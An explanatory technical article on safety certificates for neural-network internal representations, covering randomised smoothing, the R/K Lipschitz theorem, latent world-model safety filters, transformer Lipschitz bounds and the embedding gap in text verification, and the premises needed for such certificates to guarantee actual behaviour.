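# Safety guarantees on internal representations and whether they carry over to behaviour

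## What it means to certify a representation

A safety guarantee for a machine-learning system is a proof, or a bound with a stated probability, that the system will not do some unwanted thing. For example, the guarantee might be that a content filter will not pass a toxic message or that a robot arm will not knock over a glass. Engineers mostly cannot prove such statements directly for large neural networks or for robots that work from camera images, so many researchers prove something about an internal representation instead. The representation may be the numbers in one layer of a network, the vector that stands for a sentence, or the compressed state on which a robot's learned model of its surroundings runs. Such a proof guarantees safe behaviour only with a further argument that connects the representation to what the system does. That argument has its own premises, and any of them can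 be false even if the proof is correct.

### Hidden layers, embeddings and world models

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers in them are activations. For a given input, one layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A claim about a layer is usually about a region of that space, for instance that the remaining layers give every point inside a certain box a score above 0.5.

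Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector, sends the vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. It then adds a token to the text and runs again. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the inside of this stack as a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After ten blocks, the vector is the original token vector plus everything those blocks have added. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, stated the consequence as a formal proposition: in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across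 layers and positions. They left aside newer designs that share stored attention data across layers or run several streams in parallel.

An embedding maps something discrete, such as a word or a sentence, to a vector. The first step of a transformer embeds single tokens, and separate encoders embed whole sentences. A good sentence encoder places paraphrases close together, so a region around one vector can stand for many ways of asking the same question. Recovering text from a vector is hard, though. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that any grid of pixel values is an image, whereas most vectors in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence.

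Latent world models help control robots and other machines. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes their two parts. An encoder compresses sensor data, mainly camera images, into a latent state, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A planner can use both to try out actions in the latent space before the robot moves. In one of the paper's simulations, the latent state was a vector of 544 numbers.

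### The vocabulary

The same terms apply to all these cases. The *encoder* is the map from inputs or physical states to the representation; for a hidden layer, it is all of the network up to that layer. The *surrogate space* is the space that contains the representation. The *downstream map* is everything the system computes after the representation, up to its output. A *certificate* is a proof, or a bound with a stated probability, that a property holds for every point of a given set. The *certified set* is the region of the surrogate space that the certificate covers. *Transfer* is the step from a certificate in the surrogate space to a guarantee about behaviour.

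The word certificate comes from research on robust classifiers, where it has a narrower sense. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a radius around an input within which no change to the input alters the predicted class. One way to calculate such a radius uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two points. For Euclidean distances, the radius is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores divided by √2 times the constant.

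Brau and colleagues caution that their certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at some input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. This matters more inside a network, because nobody can look at a vector of activations and see that it represents something harmless, the way a person can look at an image and see that its label is wrong.

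### Why anyone certifies the inside

An alternative to certifying a representation is to prove the statement directly about the network's inputs and outputs. Doing this exactly is hard even for simple networks. For networks built from ReLUs, a common piecewise-linear function, the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with network size. Practical tools therefore compute bounds. They pass a whole set of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and keep, at every step, a shape large enough to contain all possible results. The shape is nearly always somewhat too large, and the excess grows with depth.

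Attention makes this much worse. It relies on the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each by the total, so every attention weight depends on every score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, worked out the exact worst case for this step, given an interval for each score, and built the result into a standard verifier. Their test models were tiny. One distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, using images cut into 16 patches. The share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify against changes of up to 0.03 per pixel rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. On synthetic attention problems with 32 or more tokens, neither the new method nor an older softmax bound certified any of 600 trials. Some of those cases may really have been fragile, but the proved bounds were far below the worst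 outcome any attack produced, which suggests that loose bounds account for much of the failure.

Training can keep a network's Lipschitz constant small from the start, but this reduces accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 145 million parameters under such limits. They first modified self-attention, because its usual form has no global Lipschitz constant. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. A radius computed from that bound would be too small to contain any change worth guarding against. The model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so it runs nowhere near the theoretical worst case that a proof has to cover.

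Checking inputs one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier with only black-box access may in the worst case have to query a constant fraction of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of exactly 20 tokens.

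Robustness is also harder to define for text, a problem that faster computers would not solve. A robustness claim needs a neighbourhood, a set of inputs that should be treated the same way. For images, "every pixel within 0.03 of the original" works fairly well, because a person sees the same picture. Token sequences have no such obvious neighbourhood. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for verifying only the last step of a prompt-screening classifier. The other is that bounds through a deep transformer are loose.

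Text has neighbourhoods under edit distance, a proper mathematical distance that counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipsLev, a method that trains convolutional text classifiers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1 in that distance. Such certificates work well for misspellings but poorly for meaning, since inserting "not" and a space takes four edits and reverses a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may take fifty. The field still lacks a neighbourhood of token sequences that follows meaning and that a verifier can handle.

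In robotics the motive is different, because some constraints have no usable description in physical coordinates. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody can write a formula for "about to spill" from the position of every sweet, but people can label images in which a spill has happened. A classifier trained on those labels marks a failure region in the latent space, and a further computation estimates the latent states from which the robot cannot avoid reaching that region. The filter they built on this cut safety failures by 63.6% relative to an imitation-trained policy, which is an experimental result rather than a proof. They note that even a perfect solution to the latent problem would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier.

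In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the difficulty of constructing barrier functions, which prove that a system cannot leave a safe set. Constructing them is NP-hard in general, but the search is more manageable in a latent space because it has fewer dimensions.

### The four premises of transfer

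Here x is an input or a physical state, E is the encoder, C is the certified set and G is the downstream map. The certificate establishes that every point of C has some property P. Four further premises are enough to turn this into a guarantee about behaviour.

*Reach* is the premise that the inputs or states in scope fall in the certified set and stay there. For a single pass through a network, this means E(x) lies in C for every x in scope; for a system that runs over time, it must also hold at every later moment. The scope is easy to overstate. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a solver-checked circuit that closes quotation marks in a language model the size of GPT-2. The paper limits every formal claim to a declared domain of prompts and includes a counterexample from outside that domain.

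*Meaning* is the premise that the latent property implies the behavioural one. Suppose P is the property that a vector lies on the "toxic" side of some boundary. The vectors on that side must then be the ones that lead the filter to block the message, and the messages must be toxic in the sense people care about. The first condition can be settled mathematically, but the second depends on examples and human judgement.

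*Fidelity* is the premise that any model of how the representation changes over time is accurate within a known error. It does not apply to certificates that use no such model, such as those for a single pass through a fixed network, but certificates for world models depend on it heavily. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that latent safety filters rely on futures imagined by the latent model, both in training and in use. It gives an example in which the training data contain no instance of the robot entering the failure region. A designer can allow for a known error with a safety margin, but has no basis for choosing that margin when the size of the error is unknown.

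*Cut* is the premise that the output depends on the input only through the certified representation, so that the output equals G(E(x)). It holds when the certified activations form a complete cut, a set through which every path from input to output passes. In a standard transformer, the residual stream after a given block, taken at all token positions together, is a complete cut for the prediction of the next token. The stream at one position generally is not, because attention in later blocks also uses earlier positions. A single direction within the stream is even further from being a complete cut. A certificate that covers the first token of an answer does not cover the second unless it also covers the new position, because the model starts again from the text for each new token.

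Side routes of this kind are common in trained networks. In its GPT-2-scale experiment, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* froze the model's original pathways for the same task and measured their effect, but left them in place beside the verified circuit. Later components can also partly offset the removal of an earlier one, an effect known as self-repair.

Given the certificate, the four premises imply that the system's output is safe for every x in scope. Reach implies that E(x) lies in C, so the certificate shows that E(x) has property P. Meaning then implies that G(E(x)) is safe, and Cut implies that G(E(x)) is what the system actually outputs. Fidelity supports Reach, because the claim that a moving representation stays in C usually rests on a model of its motion. The premises are sufficient but not necessary. A system may still behave well when one of them fails, but the certificate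 then does not guarantee that it will.

### Representations that determine behaviour and representations that report on it

The representation in a network's later layers determines its behaviour. The downstream map is software with known weights, and whether Cut holds depends on how the network's components are connected. If the downstream map is too complicated to analyse, an analyst can move the certificate closer to the output, where the remaining computation is simple. Kezins and colleagues move it as far as possible, certifying only the final linear layer and the function that turns its result into a score. Their calculation is exact, but they state that it gives no guarantee about the transformer underneath. Moving the certificate towards the output makes Meaning and Cut easier to establish but leaves more of the network for Reach to account for.

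A robot's latent state represents the world and affects it only through the actions that the controller bases on that state. Physics determines whether the sweets spill or stay in the bag. Lutkus and colleagues therefore distinguish two closed loops, one in which the controller acts on the latent model and one in which it acts on the true system. They call a guarantee about the latent loop "not immediately useful" by itself, because that loop exists only to reduce computation.

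Cut cannot hold literally here, because the system does not compute the physical state's safety from the latent state. A stronger version of Meaning has to replace it. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) defines a certificate for this setting as a function on the latent space whose value at each point never exceeds the true safety value of any reachable physical state that maps to that point. If the function is non-negative, the true value is too. An encoder that compresses maps many physical states to the same latent point, and the set of these states is called a fibre. The inequality has to hold for the least safe reachable state on each fibre, whichever state the robot is in.

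*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) distinguishes two stages at which information about safety can be lost. The sensors may never register it, as when a camera cannot show how full an opaque cup is. Or the encoder may drop information that the image contains, as when a small obstacle contributes little to the training objective. A second encoder working from the same image can recover what the first one dropped, but not what the sensors never registered.

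### A worked example

A system with two input numbers, a and b, is enough to show how each premise can fail. The certified layer keeps only a, so h = a. The output is h + s·b, where s is a fixed weight, and outputs above 1 are unsafe. The certificate covers all values of h up to 0.5 and proves that h contributes at most 0.5 to the output.

| Weight s | Input (a, b) | Layer h | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
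| 0 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Safe; the certificate transfers |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.5 | 1.3 | Unsafe; Cut fails |
| 0 | (1.2, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.2 | Unsafe; Reach fails |

When s = 0, the second number, b, does not affect the output. Every input with a up to 0.5 gives an output of at most 0.5, so the guarantee on the layer is also a guarantee on behaviour. When s = 1, the layer has the same value and the certificate still holds, but b bypasses the layer and raises the output to 1.3. In the last row there is no bypass, but a = 1.2 puts h outside the certified set, so the certificate does not apply.

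The guarantee can still hold when Cut fails. If someone can show separately that b never exceeds 0.5, the output with s = 1 is at most 1, which satisfies the guarantee with no margin. This requires a second proof, about a quantity that the original certificate did not cover.

The other two premises, Meaning and Fidelity, can also fail. Suppose s = 0 and harm begins at 0.4, but the designers mistakenly set the limit at 1. An input with a = 0.5 then satisfies the certificate and does harm, because Meaning fails. Or suppose a changes over time, and a model of its motion predicts that it will stay at 0.5. If a instead rises by 0.01 at each step, h leaves the certified set at the first step and the output passes 1 at step 51. Fidelity fails in this case, and a short test could miss such a small drift.

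So far the sum has been the output of a network, and anyone with access to the weights can read off s. Now suppose instead that (a, b) is a physical state, a + b is a temperature that must not exceed 1, and the encoder keeps only h = a. The states (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.8) lie on the same fibre, but their temperatures are 0.6 and 1.3. A rule based only on the current value of h must treat them alike, so it either accepts the dangerous state or refuses the safe one.

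## Turning a robustness radius inside the network into one on inputs

The premises are easiest to check for a classifier that reads an input once and returns a label. Suppose someone has proved that the label stays the same as long as a layer's activations move by less than R. If those activations form a complete cut, checking Reach means finding how far the input can move before the activations move by R.

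### Randomised smoothing

Many such radii come from randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put in its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, classifies the noisy copies and returns the most common label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies only to it. The original classifier's label may still change after a tiny change to x.

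The radius follows from a limit on how quickly the vote can change as x moves. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x receives label A, and move x by a distance d. If d is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies around the old and new positions overlap heavily, so p cannot fall by much. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, p falls fastest when a flat boundary separates the points labelled A from the rest and x moves straight towards it.

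In that worst case the distance from x to the boundary follows from p. It is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. After the move, the probability of label A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half, so A keeps its majority, as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other arrangement of labels loses votes at most as fast, which gives the certified radius

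R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. If the probability q of the second most common label is also known, the radius improves to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound in its place. The certificate therefore holds with a stated probability. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. The number of samples also limits the radius. With 100,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.99993, so no radius can exceed about 3.8σ.

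### The R/K theorem

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, moved the noise inside the network to save time. Their system runs the encoder once, adds noise to the resulting activations and repeats only the part of the network after the encoder. The derivation above applies unchanged and yields a radius R in the latent space. They write that a guarantee for the second part of the network is "frustratingly useless" by itself, because attackers change images, not activations.

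The step back to images takes one line. Let the encoder E have Lipschitz constant K, and let x′ be any input closer to x than R/K. Then

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖ < R,

so E(x′) lies inside the certified ball and the smoothed classifier gives x′ the same label as x. The certified radius on inputs is therefore at least R/K. (Zeng and colleagues' theorem as printed places the Lipschitz condition on the second part of the network, but their proof correctly uses it for the encoder.) The deployed system has to take the same noisy vote at the same layer, since the certificate concerns that vote.

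The table shows what happens to the radius of 0.64 for colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Image files usually store each number in steps of 1/255.

| K | Input radius | Allowed change if only one number changes | Allowed change if all 3,072 change equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 163 steps | 2.9 steps |
| 10 | 0.064 | 16 steps | 0.29 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.00064 | 0.16 steps | 0.0029 steps |

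At K = 1,000, the radius is smaller than the smallest possible change to one of the image's stored numbers. The certified ball then contains no storable image except the original, so the certificate is valid but vacuous. For this R, that happens when K exceeds about 163.

We can't infer anything about inputs from a latent radius without knowing K. If an engineer doubles every activation and doubles σ to match, R and K both double and the input radius doesn't change. Zeng and colleagues use a similar rescaling argument to conclude that restricting encoders to K = 1 loses no generality. That conclusion is correct, but their own encoders preserve every distance, which is a stricter condition. An encoder with K = 1 may shrink some distances, as a useful classifier often should.

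The theorem gives a lower bound that is often loose. K measures the greatest stretching anywhere in the input space, but only the stretching near x, in directions that could change the label, is relevant. Estimating K loosens the bound further. As Brau and colleagues explain, multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a bound on K and takes little computation, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Fifty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound on K of about 10^15.

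### Encoders with a known constant

Zeng and colleagues avoided the estimate by building the encoder from layers that preserve distances exactly. They made the linear layers orthogonal, so these rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also replaced the usual ReLU function, which shortens vectors by setting negative numbers to zero, with GroupSort, which only sorts the numbers within small groups. The encoder therefore has K = 1 by design, and the latent radius applies unchanged to the image.

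They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. At σ = 0.5, their method had an average certified radius of 0.533, compared with 0.564 for ordinary smoothing. Its accuracy was 66.7% instead of 68.2%, and it took 7.8 seconds per image instead of 12.7. It saved time by skipping layers, even though the latent space had 32,768 dimensions, more than ten times as many as the image. Moving the noise deeper made the system faster but less accurate. With 13 of the network's 18 skip connections made orthogonal, accuracy without noise was 79.4%, compared with 93.2% for the ordinary network. Zeng and colleagues suspect that layers with a constant of 1 limit what the encoder can express.

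A linear projection also has K = 1, and it allows a sharper result. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) reduce an image to its principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and add noise there. Because the encoder is a fixed linear map, they can describe exactly which image changes keep the activations inside the latent ball. These changes form a cylinder with radius R in the directions the projection keeps and no limit in the directions it discards, apart from the limits on valid pixel values. The R/K theorem would certify only the ball of radius R inside this cylinder, which is why Pfrommer and colleagues call the orthogonal-encoder bound highly conservative.

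On an ordinary classifier, attacks confined to the discarded directions succeeded about as often as unrestricted attacks when allowed roughly four times the change per pixel. Projection removes this weakness by construction. On CIFAR-10, with 450 of 3,072 dimensions kept, accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing, and the median volume of the certified region rose from 10^−4377 to 10^−3175. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball gains that much volume when its radius grows about 2.5 times. The gain is almost entirely in the discarded directions, since the radii in the projected space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing.

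### Transformers

The standard attention layer has no finite K. At each position, the layer takes dot products between that position's vector and the others, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average. Each score is a product of two inputs, so the effect of changing one token's vector depends on how large the other vectors are.

Three one-number tokens with the values 0, t and −t are enough to show this, with all learned weights set to 1. At the first position, all scores are zero, so the three attention weights are equal and the output is zero. If the first token rises from 0 to a tiny number h, the attention weight on t grows, the weight on −t shrinks, and the output changes by about (1/3 + 2t²/3)h. That is about 67h when t = 10 and 6,667h when t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the ratio of output change to input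 change for every input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for standard multi-head attention and for every usual way of measuring vector length.

A Lipschitz constant exists on any bounded region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, collects several local bounds and notes that they grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. A local constant can serve as K in the theorem if it holds everywhere within a distance s of x. The certified input radius is then the smaller of s and R/K.

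The alternative is to change the architecture and train under a constraint. Throughout training, Newhouse and colleagues capped the largest singular value of every weight matrix, which is the matrix's Lipschitz constant. Their results on image classifiers show that some of the looseness is avoidable. Two small networks reached the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound withstood attacks better. A transformer with two million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2.

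The approach failed at 145 million parameters, where the model matched its baseline only with a bound of 10^264. Dividing a latent radius of 0.64 by that bound gives an input radius of about 10^−264. (Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by root mean square rather than Euclidean length, but this makes no practical difference at this scale.) Even their baseline was far smaller and weaker than any current language model.

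Even if K were small, the input radius would be hard to apply to text. A language model's K relates distances between embedded token vectors, and a writer can replace a token but cannot move its vector by 0.064. The certificate covers a change of wording only if the vectors of the new wording fall inside the ball, and most of the ball may not correspond to any text.

### Certificates in a generator's latent space

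In some work the latent space comes before the image, which reverses the meaning of the radius. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses only these to choose a label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Interpretable but Fragile?* whether such models are more robust than ordinary classifiers. They used image generators, which turn a random vector into a picture, and added a layer inside each one that encodes which concepts the picture should show.

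They certified two quantities. The first is a radius in the space of the random vectors, which they obtained with Gaussian noise and the formula above. The second is a number of concepts. They switched each concept on or off at random with a fixed probability, took a vote over the resulting pictures, and calculated how many switches can never change the winning label.

On pictures of birds, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger radius, and the bottleneck model did not consistently withstand more concept changes. Direct attacks gave a different ranking, with the bottleneck model withstanding attacks on the random vector better and attacks on the concepts worse. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both models had almost identical radii. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to well-separated classes, but the sampling budget would produce the same result. With 1,000 samples at their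 confidence level, a unanimous vote supports a radius of at most about 2.5σ, so two very robust models would look the same.

If the latent certificate has a radius of 0.2, every picture that the generator makes from a vector within 0.2 of the original receives the same label. An advantage is that these pictures can include changes that no small pixel ball would contain, such as a slightly different pose.

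The latent radius R does not imply any radius in pixels. Here K belongs to the generator, which maps latent vectors to images. Multiplying R by K limits how far the covered images can lie from the original, but it does not show that every image within that distance is covered. Dividing R by K has no meaning here. Camera noise or a sticker will usually produce an image that the generator cannot make, so there is no latent vector to which the certificate could apply. Photographs pose the same problem, because the smoothed classifier needs a latent vector before it can add noise. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not replace robustness tests on pixels. They also kept only images on which both models agreed and treated the shared answer as correct, so the certificates cover whether a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct.

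### Knowledge continuity

Text has no good distance between inputs in which to measure the input radius R/K. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures distance only inside the network and replaces the worst case with an average over the data.

The basic quantity is volatility, which compares an example with others for which the model gives a different output. For each pair, the ratio is the difference between their losses (the scores that measure how wrong the model is) divided by the distance between them at a chosen layer. The example's volatility is the average of this ratio over all draws of the other example. A model is knowledge continuous with constant v if the volatility, averaged over the data, is below v. A Lipschitz constant limits the largest ratio instead of the average.

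The main theorem concerns a reference set A of examples, a distance r at the layer and a loss difference t. Let A′ be the examples whose loss differs from that of a randomly drawn example by more than t on average. If all distances at the layer are below B, the theorem gives

P(A′ | within r of A) ≤ v·r / ( t·(1 − exp[−c(r/B − √log(1/P(A)))²]) ),

where c is a positive constant. For a layer with no limit on distances, the bound becomes v·r / (t·(1 − P(A))). The intended reading is that when average volatility is low, few examples close to A have an unusual loss.

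As printed, the inequality cannot be right for small r. A counterexample has three equally likely examples with different outputs, each one unit from the others at the layer, with losses of 0, 0.5 and 1. The set A contains the first and the last. The average volatility is 2/3, so v = 0.7 is a valid constant. With r = 0.01 and t = 0.4, the version for unlimited distances gives a probability of at most about 5%. But the only examples within 0.01 of A are its own two members, and the loss of each differs from that of a random example by 0.5 on average, which is more than t, so the true probability is 100%. An average over all pairs mostly reflects pairs that are far apart, and it cannot by itself bound what happens close to a particular set. Until the inequality is corrected, perhaps by restricting r, it is safer to treat knowledge continuity as a measurement than as a certificate.

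Even with a corrected theorem, averaging would greatly weaken the guarantee. Sun and colleagues say that their definition ignores untypical examples, however volatile. They consider this necessary for language, where many possible inputs have no correct answer and parts of the layer's space match no input. But it is a serious loss for security, because a prompt that occurs once in a million and has a volatility of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average, and an attacker can send that prompt every time.

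Across a range of language models that classified film reviews, average volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often a word-substitution attack succeeded. Adding volatility to the training objective raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy under that attack from 63.9% to 87.8%. However, a guarantee about changes to inputs still needs K, because the product of the earlier layers' Lipschitz constants reappears in the formula that Sun and colleagues derive.

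### Unseen domains

Related work certifies a model's performance on new kinds of data, called domains, such as photographs for a model trained on cartoons and sketches. In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) calculate the worst average loss over all distributions within a given distance of the training data. They measure this distance at the last layer before the output, which they argue is better than measuring it in pixels because different domains lie closer together there.

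The paper's main example is a model trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees. It classifies digits rotated by 75 degrees with about 95% accuracy, yet in pixel space these digits are about five times as far from the training data as the nearest distribution on which the model gets everything wrong. Any worst-case guarantee that reaches that far also covers this distribution, so it is worthless. Using the distance to this distribution as the unit also answers the objection that anyone can bring domains closer together by shrinking all the activations, because the unit shrinks too.

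The calculation is also much easier at the last layer, because only a linear map and a softmax follow it. Certifying with a sample of 1,000 points took about a minute. The worst case might consist of activations that no image produces, but on rotated digits the result hardly changed when Mehra and colleagues restricted the search to activations of actual images.

Their own experiments, however, show that distance from the training data predicts performance poorly. For one model trained on cartoons and sketches, accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% on new domains at the same distance of 1.2. Accuracy on art and photographs differed by about 15 points, although both were about equally far from the training data. The certified worst-case loss was also far above the measured loss. In another training run, the loss on art was 1.16, while the certified loss was 11.57. Training against the worst case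 narrowed such gaps but usually reduced accuracy somewhat.

It is harder to know whether a new domain lies inside the certified distance. If the encoder had a known Lipschitz constant K, a certified distance ρ at the layer would cover every input shift of size up to ρ/K. Mehra and colleagues do not use such a constant, which makes their method practical for large networks but means that a user has to measure how far away the new domain is. Their distance only matches examples with the same label, so measuring it requires labelled data from the new domain, and anyone who has such data can measure the model's accuracy directly. Certifying at the last layer is therefore preferable because the calculation is easier, but the shorter distances there are not evidence that the guarantee covers more domains.

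Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, bring K back. They train an encoder with K = 1 to keep features whose relation to the label is stable across training domains, and then apply the R/K theorem. One test used digits whose colour predicts the label in training and misleads in the test. Their method classified 64.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 27.2% for the best alternative, and the average certified radius was 0.247, compared with 0.052. (Wrong answers count as a radius of zero.)

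The improvement is an experimental result. Their theorem about different domains states that two inputs with identical latent vectors receive the same label and radius, which is true of any classifier that uses only the latent vector. It does not show that the encoder will give a red 3 and a green 3 the same vector. The radius of an individual test image does not depend on such a match, because the system computes it at that image, whatever its domain. The radius guarantees that the label will not change under small perturbations, even if the label is wrong because the model relied on colour.

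## Whether the certified region matches real inputs

The R/K theorem gives the distance a particular input can move. Many certificates for text and camera images start instead from a collection of examples, such as harmful messages or photographs of a runway. Researchers either draw a region around the examples' representations or train a generator to imitate the examples. A verifier then proves that the system behaves properly everywhere in the region. The value of this proof depends on how well the region matches the inputs the system will receive.

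### Three mismatches

Suppose a filter must block harmful messages, and a verifier checks that it blocks every point in a box around the activations of known harmful messages. The box may not match real inputs in three ways. Some harmful messages may have activations outside it, some points inside it may not correspond to any message, and some harmless messages may have activations inside it, where the verifier requires the filter to block them.

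| Mismatch | If the check passes | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The omitted messages have no guarantee | The failure concerns only points in the box |
| Surplus | The guarantee holds for every message in the box | The failure may be a false alarm |
| Wrong meaning | The filter certainly blocks some harmless messages | The filter may have been right to let a point through |

Omission violates Reach and wrong meaning violates Meaning, so in either case a passed check doesn't show that the filter works. A surplus causes false alarms but doesn't make that inference unsound, because a statement that holds for every point in the box also holds for the points that messages produce. This assumes that nobody edits the activations directly, as steering methods do, since an edit can reach points that no prompt produces.

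Misinterpreting a box is most dangerous when the box is supposed to represent harmless messages. If a harmful message falls inside it and the verifier proves that the filter lets every point in the box through, the proof guarantees that the filter will let through a message it was designed to block.

Resizing the box rarely solves the problem, because a larger box leaves out fewer messages but usually includes more empty space and more messages of the other kind.

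### The embedding gap

Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Casadio and colleagues use this example because people can ask in many different ways, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?" A system can detect these questions by embedding each sentence as a vector and passing the vector to a small classifier. In their first experiments, each vector had 30 numbers. A verifier can try to prove that the classifier labels every point in a region around known questions as such a question.

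Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a certified region and the sentences it is meant to represent. The term covers both surplus space in the region and sentences in it that have the wrong meaning. In their example of wrong meaning, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?" The chatbot Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the other party is human. If the encoder places the new sentence close enough to the original to fall inside the region, a proof for the region guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

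They measured the gap with two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalisability is the share of new sentences with a similar meaning whose vectors fall inside the regions. They generated 144,500 new sentences from 3,400 known questions by automatically adding typos, deleting or repeating words, changing tenses and inserting negations. They generated another 11,209 from 989 medical queries in the same way, but also included rephrasings by a language model.

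| Regions | Robot questions: regions verified | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: regions verified | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cube around each sentence, reaching 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| A cube around each sentence, reaching 0.05 each way | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One box around the whole class, shrunk to exclude known sentences of the other class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

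The small cubes are easy to verify but almost empty. For the medical queries, they contained 10 of the 11,209 variants. In 30 dimensions, making the cubes ten times wider multiplies their volume by 10^30, and nearly all the proofs fail.

Even these figures overstate what the proofs cover, because generalisability counts variants in every region, verified or not. The wide cubes contain 38% of the variants of the robot questions, but the verifier could not verify any of them, so none of those variants has a guarantee. The variants are also mostly typos and small wording changes, which should be the easiest cases.

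Casadio and colleagues narrowed the gap by drawing a box around each sentence and several of its variants, instead of a cube that extends equally in all directions. The boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than the cubes, which the researchers attribute partly to their size and partly to their shape. Training the classifier against the worst points in the boxes helped further.

Sentences with the wrong meaning are harder to remove from the box. Their shrinking procedure excludes the known sentences of the other class one at a time, but variants of an excluded sentence may remain inside. If the classifier correctly assigns those variants to the other class, the box cannot pass verification. They therefore propose reporting a third figure, the embedding error, alongside the other two.

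A later paper, *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), avoids an infinite region by having the designer list a finite set of edits that preserve a text's meaning, such as synonyms, and another set that change it, such as negations or altered quantities. The certificate takes the smallest squared distance that a meaning-changing edit moves the embedding and subtracts the largest squared distance for a meaning-preserving edit. If the result is positive, a ball around the text's embedding can contain all the listed meaning-preserving edits and none of the listed meaning-changing ones.

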